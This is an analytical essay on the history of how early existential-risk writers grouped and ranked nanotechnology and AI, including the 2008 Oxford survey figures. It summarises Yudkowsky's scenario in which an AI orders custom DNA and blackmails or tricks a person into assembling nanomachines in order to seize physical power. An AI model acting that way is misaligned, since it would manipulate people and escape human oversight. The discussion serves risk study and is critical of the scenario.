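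### How an AI would get nanotechnology

Bostrom had not explained in 2002 how a clever machine would come to control the solar system. Yudkowsky's explanation was nanotechnology.

Nerve cells fire at most about a thousand times a second, and he calculated that physics would allow a brain that ran a million times faster than ours. Such a mind would do a year's thinking every 31 seconds. It might seem that it could still act only as fast as the people who carried out its orders. Yudkowsky replied that the machine would put all its effort into getting faster hands. Molecular nanotechnology was the obvious choice, because molecules react extremely quickly and atoms are a ready supply of identical parts. He imagined one way of getting it:

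1. The AI learns enough about how proteins fold to design DNA that codes for proteins with chosen functions.
2. It emails the designs to laboratories that make DNA and proteins to order.
3. It pays, blackmails or tricks somebody into mixing the vials that arrive.
4. The proteins assemble into a crude device that can take instructions, perhaps as sound from a speaker attached to the beaker.
5. The device builds a better one, and so on until the AI has molecular nanotechnology.

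He guessed that this would take about a week after the AI understood protein folding. An AI thinking a million times faster than a human would do about 19,000 years of thinking in that week. The timetable is the weakest part of his scenario. Some of the laboratories he had in mind advertised a turnaround of 72 hours, so a week leaves time for two rounds of experiments. Chemists usually need many more, and the AI would have to replace nearly all of those rounds with calculation.

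Yudkowsky offered the sequence only as one he had thought of, and acknowledged that every added detail makes a story less likely to be true. He argued that an AI that found one path blocked would look for another. Objections to any single step therefore don't refute his conclusion, but the conclusion rests mostly on a general belief that enough intelligence will find a way.

In this scenario, the AI uses nanotechnology as its tool. Hostile replicators and a badly designed AI could destroy the biosphere with much the same machines, but they differ in who directs them. Yudkowsky also described how nanotechnology could lead to dangerous AI. In his example, a group of governments develops nanotechnology responsibly, prevents accidents with replicators and sets up worldwide defences. Nanocomputers spread anyway, because they are among the easiest and safest-looking products. Somebody then uses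 their enormous computing power to build an AI by brute force, without understanding it, and everyone dies.

The reasoning is that better hardware lets people build an AI while understanding less about intelligence. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced intelligence through vast trial and error and without any understanding. More computing power makes an AI easier to build, but there is no obvious reason it would make the AI friendlier.

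Bostrom had left open whether human extinction would count as a bang if intelligent machines survived. Yudkowsky seems to have thought it would, since he wrote that the result would be a bang if AIs defeated and exterminated humanity, but he did not argue the point.

### Friendly AI before nanotechnology

Engineers working on nanotechnology usually hoped to build defensive shields before anybody built weapons. Yudkowsky, like Bostrom before him, doubted they would. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, armies used smallpox as a weapon before there was a vaccine, and there is still no shield against a nuclear explosion. He thought AI would help people deal with nanotechnology but nanotechnology would not help them deal with AI, and concluded that he would "greatly prefer that Friendly AI precede nanotechnology".

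Bostrom had reached nearly the same conclusion in 2002, and for one of the same reasons. But Yudkowsky specified Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose makers had deliberately and successfully given it good motives. Bostrom had assumed, without saying so, that an early superintelligence would be safe enough to help. Yudkowsky also thought it acceptable to fail at both AI and friendliness, or to succeed at both, but not to succeed at AI alone. His preference is therefore a reason to speed up research on friendliness rather than AI research in general. Bostrom had not named friendliness as a protective technology.

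The other difference concerns delay. Bostrom had said only that we must face the dangers of superintelligence at some point. Yudkowsky argues that the effect of waiting depends on what happens in the meantime, because research on friendliness makes a later AI safer, while growing computing power makes it more likely that somebody careless will build one.

The invented figures used earlier for Bostrom's argument show how much this can matter. They put the chance of disaster from nanotechnology at 33 per cent if it came first and 4 per cent if a superintelligence was there to help. The chance of disaster from superintelligence was 50 per cent if it came early and 20 per cent if it came late. On these figures, it was slightly better for nanotechnology to come first. If nanocomputers raise the risk from a late superintelligence to 60 per cent, the chance of surviving both technologies is 27 per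 cent with nanotechnology first and 48 per cent with superintelligence first.

This helps only if people can choose the order in which technologies arrive. Yudkowsky thought that they could speed up or slow down a technology within limits, but probably couldn't reverse the order of two technologies if one was naturally much easier. If friendliness takes fifty years of research and nanotechnology takes twenty, preferring to have Friendly AI first doesn't help. He made the same point about enhancing human intelligence, which would make Friendly AI easier to build but might itself be harder or more dangerous.

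He had another reason for wanting AI. He argued that to last a million years, humanity would have to reduce every serious danger, including nuclear war, nanotechnological war and rogue AI, to almost zero. If the combined risk of extinction were one in 10,000 a year, the chance of lasting that long would be practically nil, and even at one in a million a year it would be only 37 per cent. He believed that human institutions could never be careful enough and that only a greater intelligence could be. He therefore described creating one as the way out, but also as "probably the single most dangerous risk we face".

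A million years is a demanding standard for survival. At an extinction risk of one in 10,000 a year, humanity has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next century, so somebody who cares mainly about that century has much less reason to gamble on a superintelligence than somebody who, like Bostrom, attaches great value to the very long future.

### Phoenix and Treder's nanofactories

Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder wrote the volume's chapter 21, *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk* (2008). GiveWell's *A conversation with Chris Phoenix on August 20, 2014* (2014) lists Phoenix as co-founder and research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology. The center had published earlier papers by the two men.

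According to the abstract of *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, most nanotechnologies, in the broad modern sense of the term, do not appear to pose significant risks of global catastrophe, but molecular manufacturing "may pose several risks of global scope and high probability". Snodin (2021), in *Nanotechnology*, made the same distinction between present-day research and mature nanotechnology.

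Bostrom and Ćirković listed what a nanofactory could make, including very strong materials, cheap solar collectors and much faster computers. It could also make ordinary weapons cheaply and in huge numbers, or weapons that nobody could make any other way. And it could make another nanofactory, so a country or group with one could soon have thousands.

The chapter groups the dangers under six headings, which the editors listed in this order:

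- war
- economic and social disruption
- destructive forms of global government
- radically enhanced intelligence
- environmental damage
- ecophagy, or grey goo

War comes first, as it does in the summary of *Small Machines, Big Choices*, Treder and Phoenix's talk at the Oxford conference, which described "a fast-moving arms race leading to global war". In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder (2005) had argued that the fear of mutual destruction and nations' dependence on one another had so far prevented a third world war. He feared that neither would hold against nanotechnology. Interdependence might fail because countries that trade with each other have something to lose by fighting, and a country that could make almost everything at home would have less to lose.

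The same machines could cause several of the other disasters. A desktop factory that makes most goods would compete with much of the world's industry at once. Cheap sensors, also on the editors' list of products, would make it easier for a government to watch everybody.

AI could enter chapter 21 under its fourth heading, which leaves open whether the enhanced intelligences would be machines or people. In either case nanotechnology would make them possible, most obviously through faster computers. Yudkowsky's AI designs its own nanotechnology, but here the nanotechnology comes first, as it does in his story about nanocomputers. In both chapters, then, nanotechnology can advance AI, but Yudkowsky gives this more weight. He describes it as a way for everybody to die even after governments have made nanotechnology safe, while in chapter 21 it is one of six headings. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology*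 (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) later treated AI in a similar way, as one of several areas that the technology would affect, along with the environment, surveillance and space travel.

Ecophagy comes last among the headings, although it had made the technology notorious. The order need not be a ranking, but it fits Phoenix and Treder's earlier work. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), they wrote that most of the threatening scenarios involved tiny manufacturing systems that run out of control or that people use to make destructive products. They thought that one fairly large, self-contained factory under central control would avoid both problems. A machine that stays on a desk and needs somebody to supply it can't spread through the environment and consume living things.

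They had claimed in 2003 that a controlled nanofactory "would pose no inherent danger". The 2008 conclusion is much more pessimistic, perhaps because the controls restrict only the people who use that factory, and a rival state could build its own without them. The editors quoted the authors' warning that many kinds of actor, from individuals to nations, might gain the power "to destroy all unprotected humans". One of these actors might be insane, an oversensitive automatic system might release the weapons by accident, or two powers might escalate a conflict until one of them used everything it had.

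One of these three routes to disaster is an accident, even though the book places the chapter under hostile acts. The accident would involve a weapon that somebody had built on purpose, much as a false alarm might start a nuclear war, whereas the grey goo story doesn't require anyone to have wanted a weapon.

### Dates, culprits and remedies

Treder and Phoenix called molecular manufacturing a "near-future development", and Treder had placed it "just over the horizon" in 2005. Yudkowsky gave no date for AI. He thought that technological revolutions usually arrive without much warning, and cited Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, who dismissed power from atoms as "moonshine" in 1933, nine years before Fermi's reactor was running. A ranking of the dangers by nearness, based only on these statements, would put nanotechnology first. Yudkowsky would have replied that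 it is too dangerous to wait for a date before starting work.

Treder, Phoenix and Yudkowsky all thought that the speed of development would matter more than when it began. For Treder and Phoenix, a major uncertainty was how long it would take before factories spread exponentially. If this took decades, governments would have time to negotiate, whereas Yudkowsky thought AI might leave them only a week.

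The two disasters also differ in who could cause them. In Yudkowsky's chapter, a single well-meaning research team can destroy the world, but a single team can also save it, because the first Friendly AI might be able to stop anybody else from building a hostile AI. He called this a first-mover effect. In chapter 21, no single group can protect the world from nanotechnology in this way, unless one power gains a monopoly. Each new owner adds another chance of madness or accident, and the number of pairs that could come into conflict grows faster still, from one pair among two powers to 45 among ten.

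This is why Phoenix and Treder concluded that, unless somebody finds adequate defences, "the number of actors trying to possess such weapons must be minimized". They thought some form of international regulation might be necessary. Yudkowsky trusted in a technical solution that one group could find. He sorted strategies by how many people have to cooperate. Some need only a local effort, some need a majority, and some, which he considered unworkable, fail if even one small group refuses to take part.

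By that test, the remedy in chapter 21 looks poor. If one insane owner can kill everyone who lacks protection, control has to be close to perfect, which requires everyone's cooperation. The remedy could also lead to another danger on the chapter's own list, an oppressive global government, because an authority strong enough to keep nanofactories out of every wrong hand would be well placed to become one. In the next chapter, the economist Bryan Caplan worried that a world government might turn totalitarian and then last a very long time because it would have no rivals.

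Yudkowsky's remedy requires far less cooperation but has to work the first time. He admitted that it was extremely difficult technically, and that hardly anyone in AI research was working on it or even considered it part of the field. He also saw little use in regulation, because nuclear inspectors can look for enriched uranium, while the raw materials of AI were already in wristwatches and dishwashers and only the knowledge was missing.

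Precautions that reduce the damage of a disaster would help more with nanotechnology than with AI. The economist Robin Hanson suggested in his chapter that a stocked refuge, perhaps in a deep mine, could preserve enough people to repopulate the world. Some of its inhabitants might survive a war fought with nanotechnological weapons, depending on the weapons, but the refuge would be useless against a superintelligence dismantling the solar system. The editors noted that Yudkowsky's scenario had few intermediate outcomes, and that we might be "either completely safe or altogether doomed".

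The chapters also depend to different degrees on whether Drexler's machines can work. Umbrello and Baum cautioned that the technology may not be feasible. If it is not, every danger that chapter 21 attributes to molecular manufacturing disappears. Yudkowsky's chapter would lose its story about nanocomputers and the fastest way it describes for an AI to gain physical power, but he wrote that an AI might find some other means of acting quickly. His arguments about goals and self-improvement do not depend on nanotechnology, although he imagined that the AI in his smiley-face example would have built some by the time it filled the galaxy.

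## Why nanotechnology and AI were grouped together

All four surveys discussed both nanotechnology and AI, and Bostrom's 2002 abstract named them together as examples of "radically transforming technologies". The pairing is not obvious, because molecular nanotechnology is a way of making things and superintelligence is a kind of mind. They also depend on different fields, since building an assembler is a problem in chemistry and building a thinking machine is one in computer science.

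Writers of the period gave or suggested several reasons for grouping nanotechnology and AI together. Each reason should appeal to some writers more than others, so the texts can help show which ones mattered.

| Possible reason for the pairing | Who should pair the two | Who should not |
|---|---|---|
| Both can multiply without further human effort | People who worry about runaway copying, who should also include engineered viruses | People who think copying is easy to prevent or beside the point |
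| Each would speed up or produce the other | People who think both are possible and expect them close together | People who expect them centuries apart, or who doubt that one is possible |
| Both would destabilise a confrontation between equal powers | People who study war between states | People who worry mainly about accidents or lone attackers |
| The writers knew one another | People connected with the Foresight Institute | Outsiders |

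### Machines that multiply

In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in Wired. He grouped nanotechnology with robotics and genetic engineering. By robotics he meant machines that might match or surpass human intelligence. The Register (2000), a British technology news site, described his main concern as destructive self-replication and reported that he thought the three technologies more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction.

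A news report reproduced by the Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy quotes Joy's other worry, that accidents and abuses would be "widely within the reach of individuals or small groups". Self-copying would help put them within reach. A group that wants a thousand nuclear bombs must find enough uranium or plutonium for all of them, whereas a group with one replicator that copies itself in a thousand seconds, Drexler's figure, would have a thousand replicators in under three hours without further work.

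Joy grouped technologies by their ability to produce things that copy themselves. Engineered viruses and bacteria do this too, so anyone who paired nanotechnology and AI for that reason should have ended up with his group of three. Leslie's 1996 list does place genetic engineering, nanotechnology and computers next to one another, but he sorted dangers by kind, and in his newspaper article he described self-copying only as a feature of nanomachines. Bostrom's 2002 paper fits Joy's reason less well. The calculating machine on its list of extinction risks does not need to copy itself. The paper does include machine minds that reproduce almost instantly, in the slow disaster Bostrom called a whimper, but that argument does not involve nanotechnology.

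The common mechanism is also only loosely shared, because "copying" means different things in the two cases. A replicator builds a complete new machine out of raw material. A computer program copies only its instructions, so the number of copies that can run is limited by the computers that already exist. The proper counterpart of a replicator would be a robot that builds robots, and it would also need mines, smelters and chip factories. If a fully automated economy of this kind could double once a year, to take an invented figure, the 66 doublings that take Drexler's replicator a little over eighteen hours would take 66 years. People would have a long time to notice and might be able to stop it.

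The machines in Good's intelligence explosion become more intelligent but not necessarily more numerous, so it does not involve copying. It resembles grey goo in that the product of each round carries out the next round. This explains why both scenarios end so suddenly, but bacteria and money in a savings account also grow this way.

Some people who worked on nanotechnology came to think that self-replication was the wrong thing to worry about. The Foresight Institute's press release *Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004) announced a paper by Drexler and Phoenix on safe ways to expand production exponentially, and called the fear of grey goo "overactive". The institute had formed around Drexler's ideas, so it had an interest in calming the public. Its later post *Self-replicating machines and risk* went further, calling self-replication "a poor criterion to use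 to judge risk", whether of a machine running away or of somebody hijacking it.

The objection to Joy's emphasis on self-replication is a good one. A desktop nanofactory could copy itself and still be unable to spread, and a machine that makes nerve gas can kill many people without copying itself. Self-replication matters most when a machine can also use materials from its surroundings, and an AI might be dangerous without either ability. Self-replication may therefore have been a poor reason for pairing the two technologies, although it could still have been the reason people paired them.

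Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist, found another similarity on a web page that recommends Joy's essay. He argued that AI working at electronic speeds could take over its own development and leave us behind before we could respond. Nanotechnology adds a radical difference in size to this difference in time scale, he wrote, and self-replication "completes the picture". On this account, the two belong together because people can't easily control things that are far too fast or too small for them.

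### Each as a route to the other

Drexler gave thinking machines a chapter of *Engines of Creation* because he expected them to develop together with assemblers. Someone has to write the program that an assembler follows. Even the simple replicator in his calculation had up to a billion atoms, each of which would need a place in the design. He expected automated engineering systems to take over much of this work. These AI programs would solve technical problems without needing to hold a conversation or pass for human.

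Drexler expected nanotechnology to help AI in turn. Assemblers could build computers much smaller and faster than those of the 1980s. He thought they might also build artificial brains modeled on real ones before anybody fully understood how real brains work, and that such a brain could think about a million times faster than ours. His chapter on dangers treated replicators and thinking machines together as basic threats to human life. He also feared that a state with both would no longer need its people as workers, and so would have less reason to keep them alive.

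Nanotechnology and AI are linked more closely than most technologies that speed up others, because each could supply what the other lacks. Computers have helped biologists enormously, for example, but computing and biology are not usually listed together as threats for that reason. Machines that could build almost anything would be limited by the designs people could give them, but an AI that could design almost anything would remove that limit. The machines would in turn let the AI build its designs without relying on people.

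Readers took up the connection quickly. An editorial about Drexler's book in COMPUTE! (1987), an American home-computer magazine, imagined in one sentence free manufacturing, artificial thinking too deep and fast for people to follow, and invisible machines that could transform a solar system in days. It also warned that the first replicators "could doom human muscle and mind to irrelevance". Replicators alone would replace only muscle, so the editor had merged the two technologies a year after the book came out.

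In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle gave "Replicators and Artificial Intelligence" its own section and reported a conservative estimate that matching a human brain would take between 10 and 1,000 teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion calculations a second). The fastest supercomputer at the time ran at a few tens of teraflops. If the low end of the estimate was right, computers built from ordinary chips had already reached it, so AI did not need assemblers to provide the hardware, and its danger depended less on nanotechnology. The low end may well be wrong, however, and nobody knew what program to run on such a computer.

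The later surveys rely on this link without always explaining it. Bostrom's argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology assumes that superintelligence would speed up nanotechnology. In Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, a hypothetical AI builds nanomachines, and the nanotechnology chapter in the same volume lists enhanced intelligence among the expected results of nanotechnology.

Leslie is the best test of whether the two risks were grouped because superintelligence could speed up nanotechnology. He put grey goo two or three centuries away, but reported that AI researchers expected computers to overtake people within one. A superintelligent computer in 2100 might considerably shorten the wait for assemblers, which would have been a reason to expect grey goo sooner, but Leslie did not bring his estimate forward. The only connection he drew was that nanomachines would carry tiny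 computers as components.

### An arms race between equals

Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, wrote *Nanotechnology and International Security* as a draft for a talk at a Foresight conference in the late 1990s. Bostrom later used its argument that nanotechnology would make arms races and crises less stable than nuclear weapons had. Gubrud thought that advanced AI might have much the same effect, but Bostrom left that out.

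Gubrud's explanation of the arms race starts with how quickly factories could copy themselves. He supposed that the basic manufacturing systems might double in as little as fifteen minutes. At that rate, a country that began its build-up fifteen minutes after its rival would have about half as many weapons, and one that began an hour late would have a sixteenth as many. Gubrud thought that even a few-to-one advantage might be enough for a successful surprise attack, so no government could safely wait to see what its rivals did.

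The race slows only when both sides have begun to run out of material and energy, which he thought might happen within hours. By then the side that started late has largely caught up, if it has similar resources and has not been destroyed. An overwhelming advantage might therefore last only a few hours, and both sides know that the leader must attack quickly or lose the chance.

Gubrud argued that crises would be unstable because opposing forces would be so close together. During the Cold War, submarines could hide in the ocean, so each side knew it could strike back after an attack. Gubrud expected both sides to fill the same seas and orbits with swarms of tiny sensors and weapons. An attacker could order all its machines to strike at the same moment, while the victim's machines could warn one another no faster than the speed of light. The closer the two forces were, the less time the victim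 would have to react.

Nuclear weapons might prevent all this, as they have prevented war between great powers so far. Gubrud thought nanotechnology could make them less effective through deep shelters for whole populations, huge numbers of interceptors, and insect-sized saboteurs that disable missiles before launch. But he pointed out that a threatened country could also use nanotechnology to build millions of nuclear warheads. He wrote that weapons on this scale ought to deter any attack, and doubted whether commanders would stay calm enough for deterrence to work. That doubt is reasonable, but it makes his conclusion less certain than his abstract, where he states flatly that the confrontation would be unstable.

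Gubrud argued that people, rather than materials, had limited the pace of weapons production in the Cold War. Workers get tired, make mistakes and go home, and soldiers resist being sent into "senseless wars". A machine that could replace a human brain in a factory, a cockpit or a headquarters would remove that limit, and its owner could copy it rather than spend twenty years educating a person. Gubrud thought AI alone might lead to "essentially the same dilemmas", even if assemblers proved unworkable, because a fully automated production system could in principle reproduce itself.

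He conceded that ordinary factories would do this much more slowly than assemblers. If automated factories took a year to double, to use the invented figure again, a country that started a month late would face a rival with only 6 per cent more weapons. It would have time to respond and much less reason to panic. AI could still make war more likely by designing new weapons quickly, or by giving leaders an army that never refuses an order. These dangers are serious, but they don't come from exponential growth in factories, which was the core of his argument about assemblers.

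Gubrud thought the worst case would be for nanotechnology to arrive at the same time as advanced AI or after it. AI would then help design the weapons, and the step from the first assembler to large armies of machines might be too quick for anybody to control. If assemblers came early, the world would have more time to understand what self-copying factories meant. By this reasoning, nanotechnology should come first, whereas Bostrom, in a paper on which Gubrud had commented, recommended developing superintelligence first. Bostrom wanted a defensive shield to follow soon after the first replicators, but Gubrud was thinking about rivals who would both have the weapons and would have less time to negotiate if development were faster.

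Treder's 2005 essay discussed nanotechnology and war without mentioning AI, which suggests that the effect on war was not the usual reason for pairing nanotechnology with AI. He argued that a country could make vast numbers of weapons overnight, and that its neighbours, having no idea how many, would be tempted to strike first. He even expected household products with a million times the computing power of the PCs of the day, but the question he raised about them was what would happen to jobs in the chip industry.

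Leslie had connected computers with war, but through their role in controlling nuclear weapons, which a fault might set off. Rees worried mainly about small groups, so an argument about equal powers would have had little bearing on his central theme. The effect on war therefore explains why Gubrud paired nanotechnology with AI, but it may not explain why anyone else did.

### The people around the Foresight Institute

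Drexler, who founded the Foresight Institute in California to prepare the public for nanotechnology, had a personal connection with AI from the start. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Drexler (2018) recalled that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had chaired his doctoral committee. Minsky also wrote the foreword to *Engines of Creation*.

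The Foresight Institute gave people who took both technologies seriously a place to meet. According to Freitas and Merkle, its members discussed how to regulate replicators throughout the 1990s and later sponsored a workshop on the subject. Joy spoke at its first conference in 1989, eleven years before his essay, and Gubrud spoke at a later one. In April 2001 Bostrom presented his survey to a special interest group at the institute's gathering for senior associates in Palo Alto. When he posted the written version on Foresight's website, he wondered whether it might become a white paper for the institute.

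In the published version, Bostrom thanked Gubrud, Treder, Freitas, Leslie, Hanson and Ćirković for comments, and Joy for discussions. In 2008, Bostrom and Ćirković edited *Global Catastrophic Risks*, to which Hanson and Treder contributed, and the editors thanked Joy and Leslie. The second and fourth surveys therefore came from an overlapping group of people, so their agreement that both technologies belong on the list is not independent.

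The members of this circle shared a subject but disagreed about what to do, and many disliked Joy's conclusion that the world should give up the dangerous technologies altogether. Treder answered that this was impractical and probably impossible, since China, Europe and Japan all had thriving nanotechnology programmes, and that it would throw away the chance to end most poverty and hunger. On an email list for Extropians, a group of technological optimists who hoped to overcome human limits, a post titled *The Future Doesn't Need Us* praised Joy's essay as thoughtful and informed but called it "quite anti-extropian". The writer had expected another cheerful Wired article.

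Acknowledgements are only limited evidence, because they show who read a draft but not whether those readers changed the author's mind. Bostrom also thanked the ethicist Peter Singer, who had no particular connection with either technology. The shared view may also have helped bring the circle together, since people who already thought that nanotechnology and AI would decide the future had good reason to seek each other out. The pairing can't have begun in the circle, because Drexler had already joined the two technologies in the book that brought most of its members together. The circle can explain how the pairing spread among the people who wrote the surveys, and perhaps why none of them felt a need to defend it.

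### Leslie and Rees outside the circle

Leslie and Rees both listed nanotechnology and AI as threats, although Leslie wrote his book five years before he commented on Bostrom's draft and Rees came to the subject from astronomy. Personal contacts therefore cannot fully explain the pairing, and the ideas must also have spread in print. A writer trying to list every threat to humanity needs only to have heard a plausible story about a danger to include it.

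The outsiders did not connect nanotechnology and AI strongly. Their books and articles treat the two separately, and deleting one would barely change the discussion of the other. By contrast, the worst case in Gubrud's paper depends on AI, and Bostrom's main reason for wanting superintelligence early depends on nanotechnology.

The writers who did connect them closely, including Drexler, Gubrud, Freitas and Merkle, and Bostrom, had all thought about how one technology would advance the other. They also all had links with Foresight, so we can't tell from their cases whether the argument or their shared connections led them to group the two. Treder belonged to the same circle, but his 2005 essay did not use the causal argument or discuss AI. The essay was short and written for a general audience, so one shouldn't make too much of this. Kuipers does not appear in any of these acknowledgements,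 yet he put the two technologies at the centre of his page after reading Joy and Vernor Vinge, the science fiction writer who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. Both cases suggest that the arguments mattered more than personal connections, and the causal argument seems the strongest of them.

### Whether the pairing was a mistake

The main objection to grouping them is that nanotechnology is a tool, which does harm mostly when somebody misuses it, whereas a superintelligence would be an agent and could do harm by pursuing goals that its makers gave it by mistake. The 2008 volume made much the same distinction by putting nanotechnology under hostile acts and AI under unintended consequences.

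Grouping nanotechnology with AI can lead to bad policy. A government that treats AI like nanotechnology may concentrate on terrorists and hostile states and overlook well-meaning laboratories. If it treats nanotechnology like AI, it may wait for a technical discovery to make nanotechnology safe. Joy's essay, for example, proposed one remedy for three technologies because he saw the same danger in each, but giving up genetic engineering would have had very different consequences from giving up assemblers, which nobody had built.

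The objection is weaker than it looks because the distinction between tool and agent does not neatly separate the two technologies. Escaped grey goo would keep replicating without anyone directing it, and its designer might be its first victim. Gubrud treated AI as a tool. He defined it as a system that could do any industrial or military job that needs human intelligence, whether or not the system is conscious. Bostrom also described a small group that controls the first superintelligence and uses it to rule the world. In a 2018 talk, Drexler asked people to rethink how superintelligence is likely to emerge. He suggested a large collection of AI services, each doing limited tasks, instead of a single mind with its own aims. If he is right, much of the danger from AI would come from misuse.

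The distinction is therefore between scenarios. It still matters, because Bostrom thought deliberate attack was the most likely nanotechnological disaster, while his leading example for superintelligence was bad programming. But a survey organised by scenario would have to group some AI scenarios with some nanotechnology scenarios.

Another argument for grouping nanotechnology with AI is that neither had a track record. Bostrom could cite an estimate that an asteroid or comet at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, or a one in 5,000 chance per century, and researchers can check that figure by counting craters. Nobody could make a similar check for replicators or superintelligent machines. Eight years after Joy's essay, Lucas Graves reported in the same magazine that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics had still not reached the level that Joy's scenario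 required.

People who study either danger can't learn by trial and error, so they have to use similar methods. They ask what physical law allows, break the problem into smaller questions and make a judgement on each. Bostrom's questions included how hard it would be to keep assemblers strictly regulated for a long time, and how likely superintelligence was to come before advanced nanotechnology. The last question requires studying both technologies.

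Judgments about both technologies are also prone to the same bias. Bostrom suspected that films and novels distort our sense of what is likely, because we have seen many stories in which heroes fight off monsters or robots and hardly any in which humanity simply dies out without warning. He called this good-story bias and thought we should correct for it by raising our estimates of dull scenarios and lowering those of exciting ones. Kuipers's reading list includes novels as well as essays, among them Greg Bear's *Blood Music*, in which microscopic cells become intelligent and absorb most of the people in North America.

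This reply justifies studying the two together, but it does not explain why people paired them. Physics experiments that destroy the Earth and the shutdown of a simulated universe also have no track record, yet Bostrom listed both without connecting them closely to AI. The reply also does not justify a common policy, since two dangers can call for the same kind of research but quite different laws.

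There was also slightly more evidence about AI than about nanotechnology. A computer had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and researchers could try to work out why their weaker programs failed, whereas no laboratory had even a weak molecular assembler to study. Existing programs still told researchers little about what a superintelligence would do.

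## When AI came to be ranked above nanotechnology

The four works ranked the two technologies in different senses, so they do not establish a single date for the change. In 1996, Leslie thought computers were a nearer danger than nanotechnology. Bostrom's 2002 list of extinction risks put a nanotechnological attack first and superintelligence fourth. In 2003, Rees worried most about biotechnology, and he wrote more about grey goo than about superintelligent computers, although he thought grey goo was a remote risk. In 2008, Bostrom and Ćirković called AI arguably the main long-term challenge, but made no claim as strong about nanotechnology.

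AI therefore ranked above nanotechnology in one sense in 1996 and below it in another in 2002. To find when AI overtook nanotechnology, we have to follow each sense separately, and the four works are too few for that. Other people compared the two technologies between 2004 and 2020, some of them numerically.

### Posner's second tier, 2004

Richard Posner, an American federal judge known for applying economics to law, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* a year after Rees's book. He examined four risks: asteroid impacts, a runaway chain reaction started by a physics experiment, global warming and bioterrorism. Parson (2007) wrote in *The Big One* that the worst cases of these risks could end advanced human civilisation or do something worse.

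Posner dealt with nanotechnology and AI more briefly. According to the Mises Institute's *Posner's Catastrophes and Ours*, a libertarian critique of the book, he thought we should be seriously concerned about nanomachines that would eat every living thing on Earth. He was also disturbed by the prospect of superintelligent robots that might kill us, enslave us or "put us in zoos".

Posner gave nanotechnology and superintelligence equal attention, but less than the four dangers he studied at length. This doesn't mean he thought them unlikely. He proposed government action against each of the four main dangers, such as more money for NASA to defend against asteroids. His economic approach required him to weigh the cost of a remedy against the harm it would prevent, and in 2004 nobody could estimate the cost of a defence against grey goo or a hostile superintelligence. That may be partly why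 he gave them less attention.

In *Catastrophe*, Peter (2005), the investor who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, praised Posner's book for its thorough and fairly unbiased summary of the risks but was disappointed that it gave so little attention to AI.

### The Oxford survey of July 2008

In the summer of 2008 Bostrom was still mentioning the two technologies together. Patterson (2008), in *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts*, quoted him as ranking nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and economic or social collapse high among the dangers of the near to middle term. Bostrom then named advanced nanotechnology and superintelligent machines as risks from technologies that people might develop. He thus treated these two risks as equally near, and as less near than the familiar dangers.

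Two weeks later, his institute held a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford, from 17 to 20 July, where the organisers gave participants an informal questionnaire. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports their best guesses at the chance that each kind of disaster would happen before 2100, at three levels of severity. The figures are medians, meaning that half of the answers were higher and half lower.

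| Danger | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
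| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Extinction from any cause | | | 19% |

AI and nanotechnology weapons tie for first place as causes of extinction, but respondents thought nanotechnology weapons twice as likely as AI to kill a billion people and two and a half times as likely to kill a million. The survey lists nanotechnology accidents separately. Adding the half a percentage point for accidents, which is only roughly legitimate with medians, puts nanotechnology as a whole slightly ahead of AI even on extinction.

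The columns also show how severe respondents expected each disaster to be if it happened. They gave AI the same chance of killing at least a billion people as of killing everyone, so a typical respondent seems to have thought that a superintelligence able to do the first would also do the second. They rated extinction from nanotechnology weapons half as likely as at least a billion deaths, and extinction from natural pandemics a hundred times less likely. AI therefore already ranked above nanotechnology in severity in 2008, although its estimated total risk of extinction was no higher.

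Bostrom's 2002 list also ordered dangers by their chance of causing extinction. It placed AI below nanotechnological attack, whereas the survey ranks them level. Nuclear war, second on Bostrom's list, is below an engineered pandemic in the survey, at a fifth of the figure for AI. Grey goo is still well behind, at a tenth of the figure for nanotechnology weapons. Because the list is one man's ranking and the survey gives the median estimate of a group, these differences aren't evidence that anybody changed their mind.

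### How much the survey can bear

Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results cautiously. They left out blank answers, which could have raised the medians considerably if some people left a question blank because they thought the risk was zero. In an invented example, 21 people answer the question about AI with a median of 5 per cent, and another ten skip it because they think there is no risk. Counting those ten as zeros would make the median the sixth lowest of the original 21 answers, which might be 1 per cent or less. If more people skipped one technology than the other for this reason, counting them could break the tie at 5 per cent. The published report plots the individual answers as dots but does not state how many people replied.

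The tie may also be partly due to rounding. People without data tend to answer 1, 5 or 10 per cent, so two dangers can easily end up with the same median even if respondents would rank them differently if pressed.

Sandberg and Bostrom named several biases that might have affected the answers. One is unpacking bias, in which people give a danger a higher total probability when they are asked about its parts separately. The questionnaire split nanotechnology into weapons and accidents but had a single question about AI, so this bias would have raised nanotechnology's total relative to AI's. The availability heuristic, in which people judge things likelier when examples come easily to mind, could have favoured either technology, since both were familiar from fiction.

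The rows also overlap. Nuclear wars are a kind of war, and a war between states with nanotechnology would count in two rows. It is also unclear where respondents would have put Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI kills everyone with nanomachines it designed. If some people counted those deaths under nanotechnology weapons, the survey's estimate of the risk from AI is too low.

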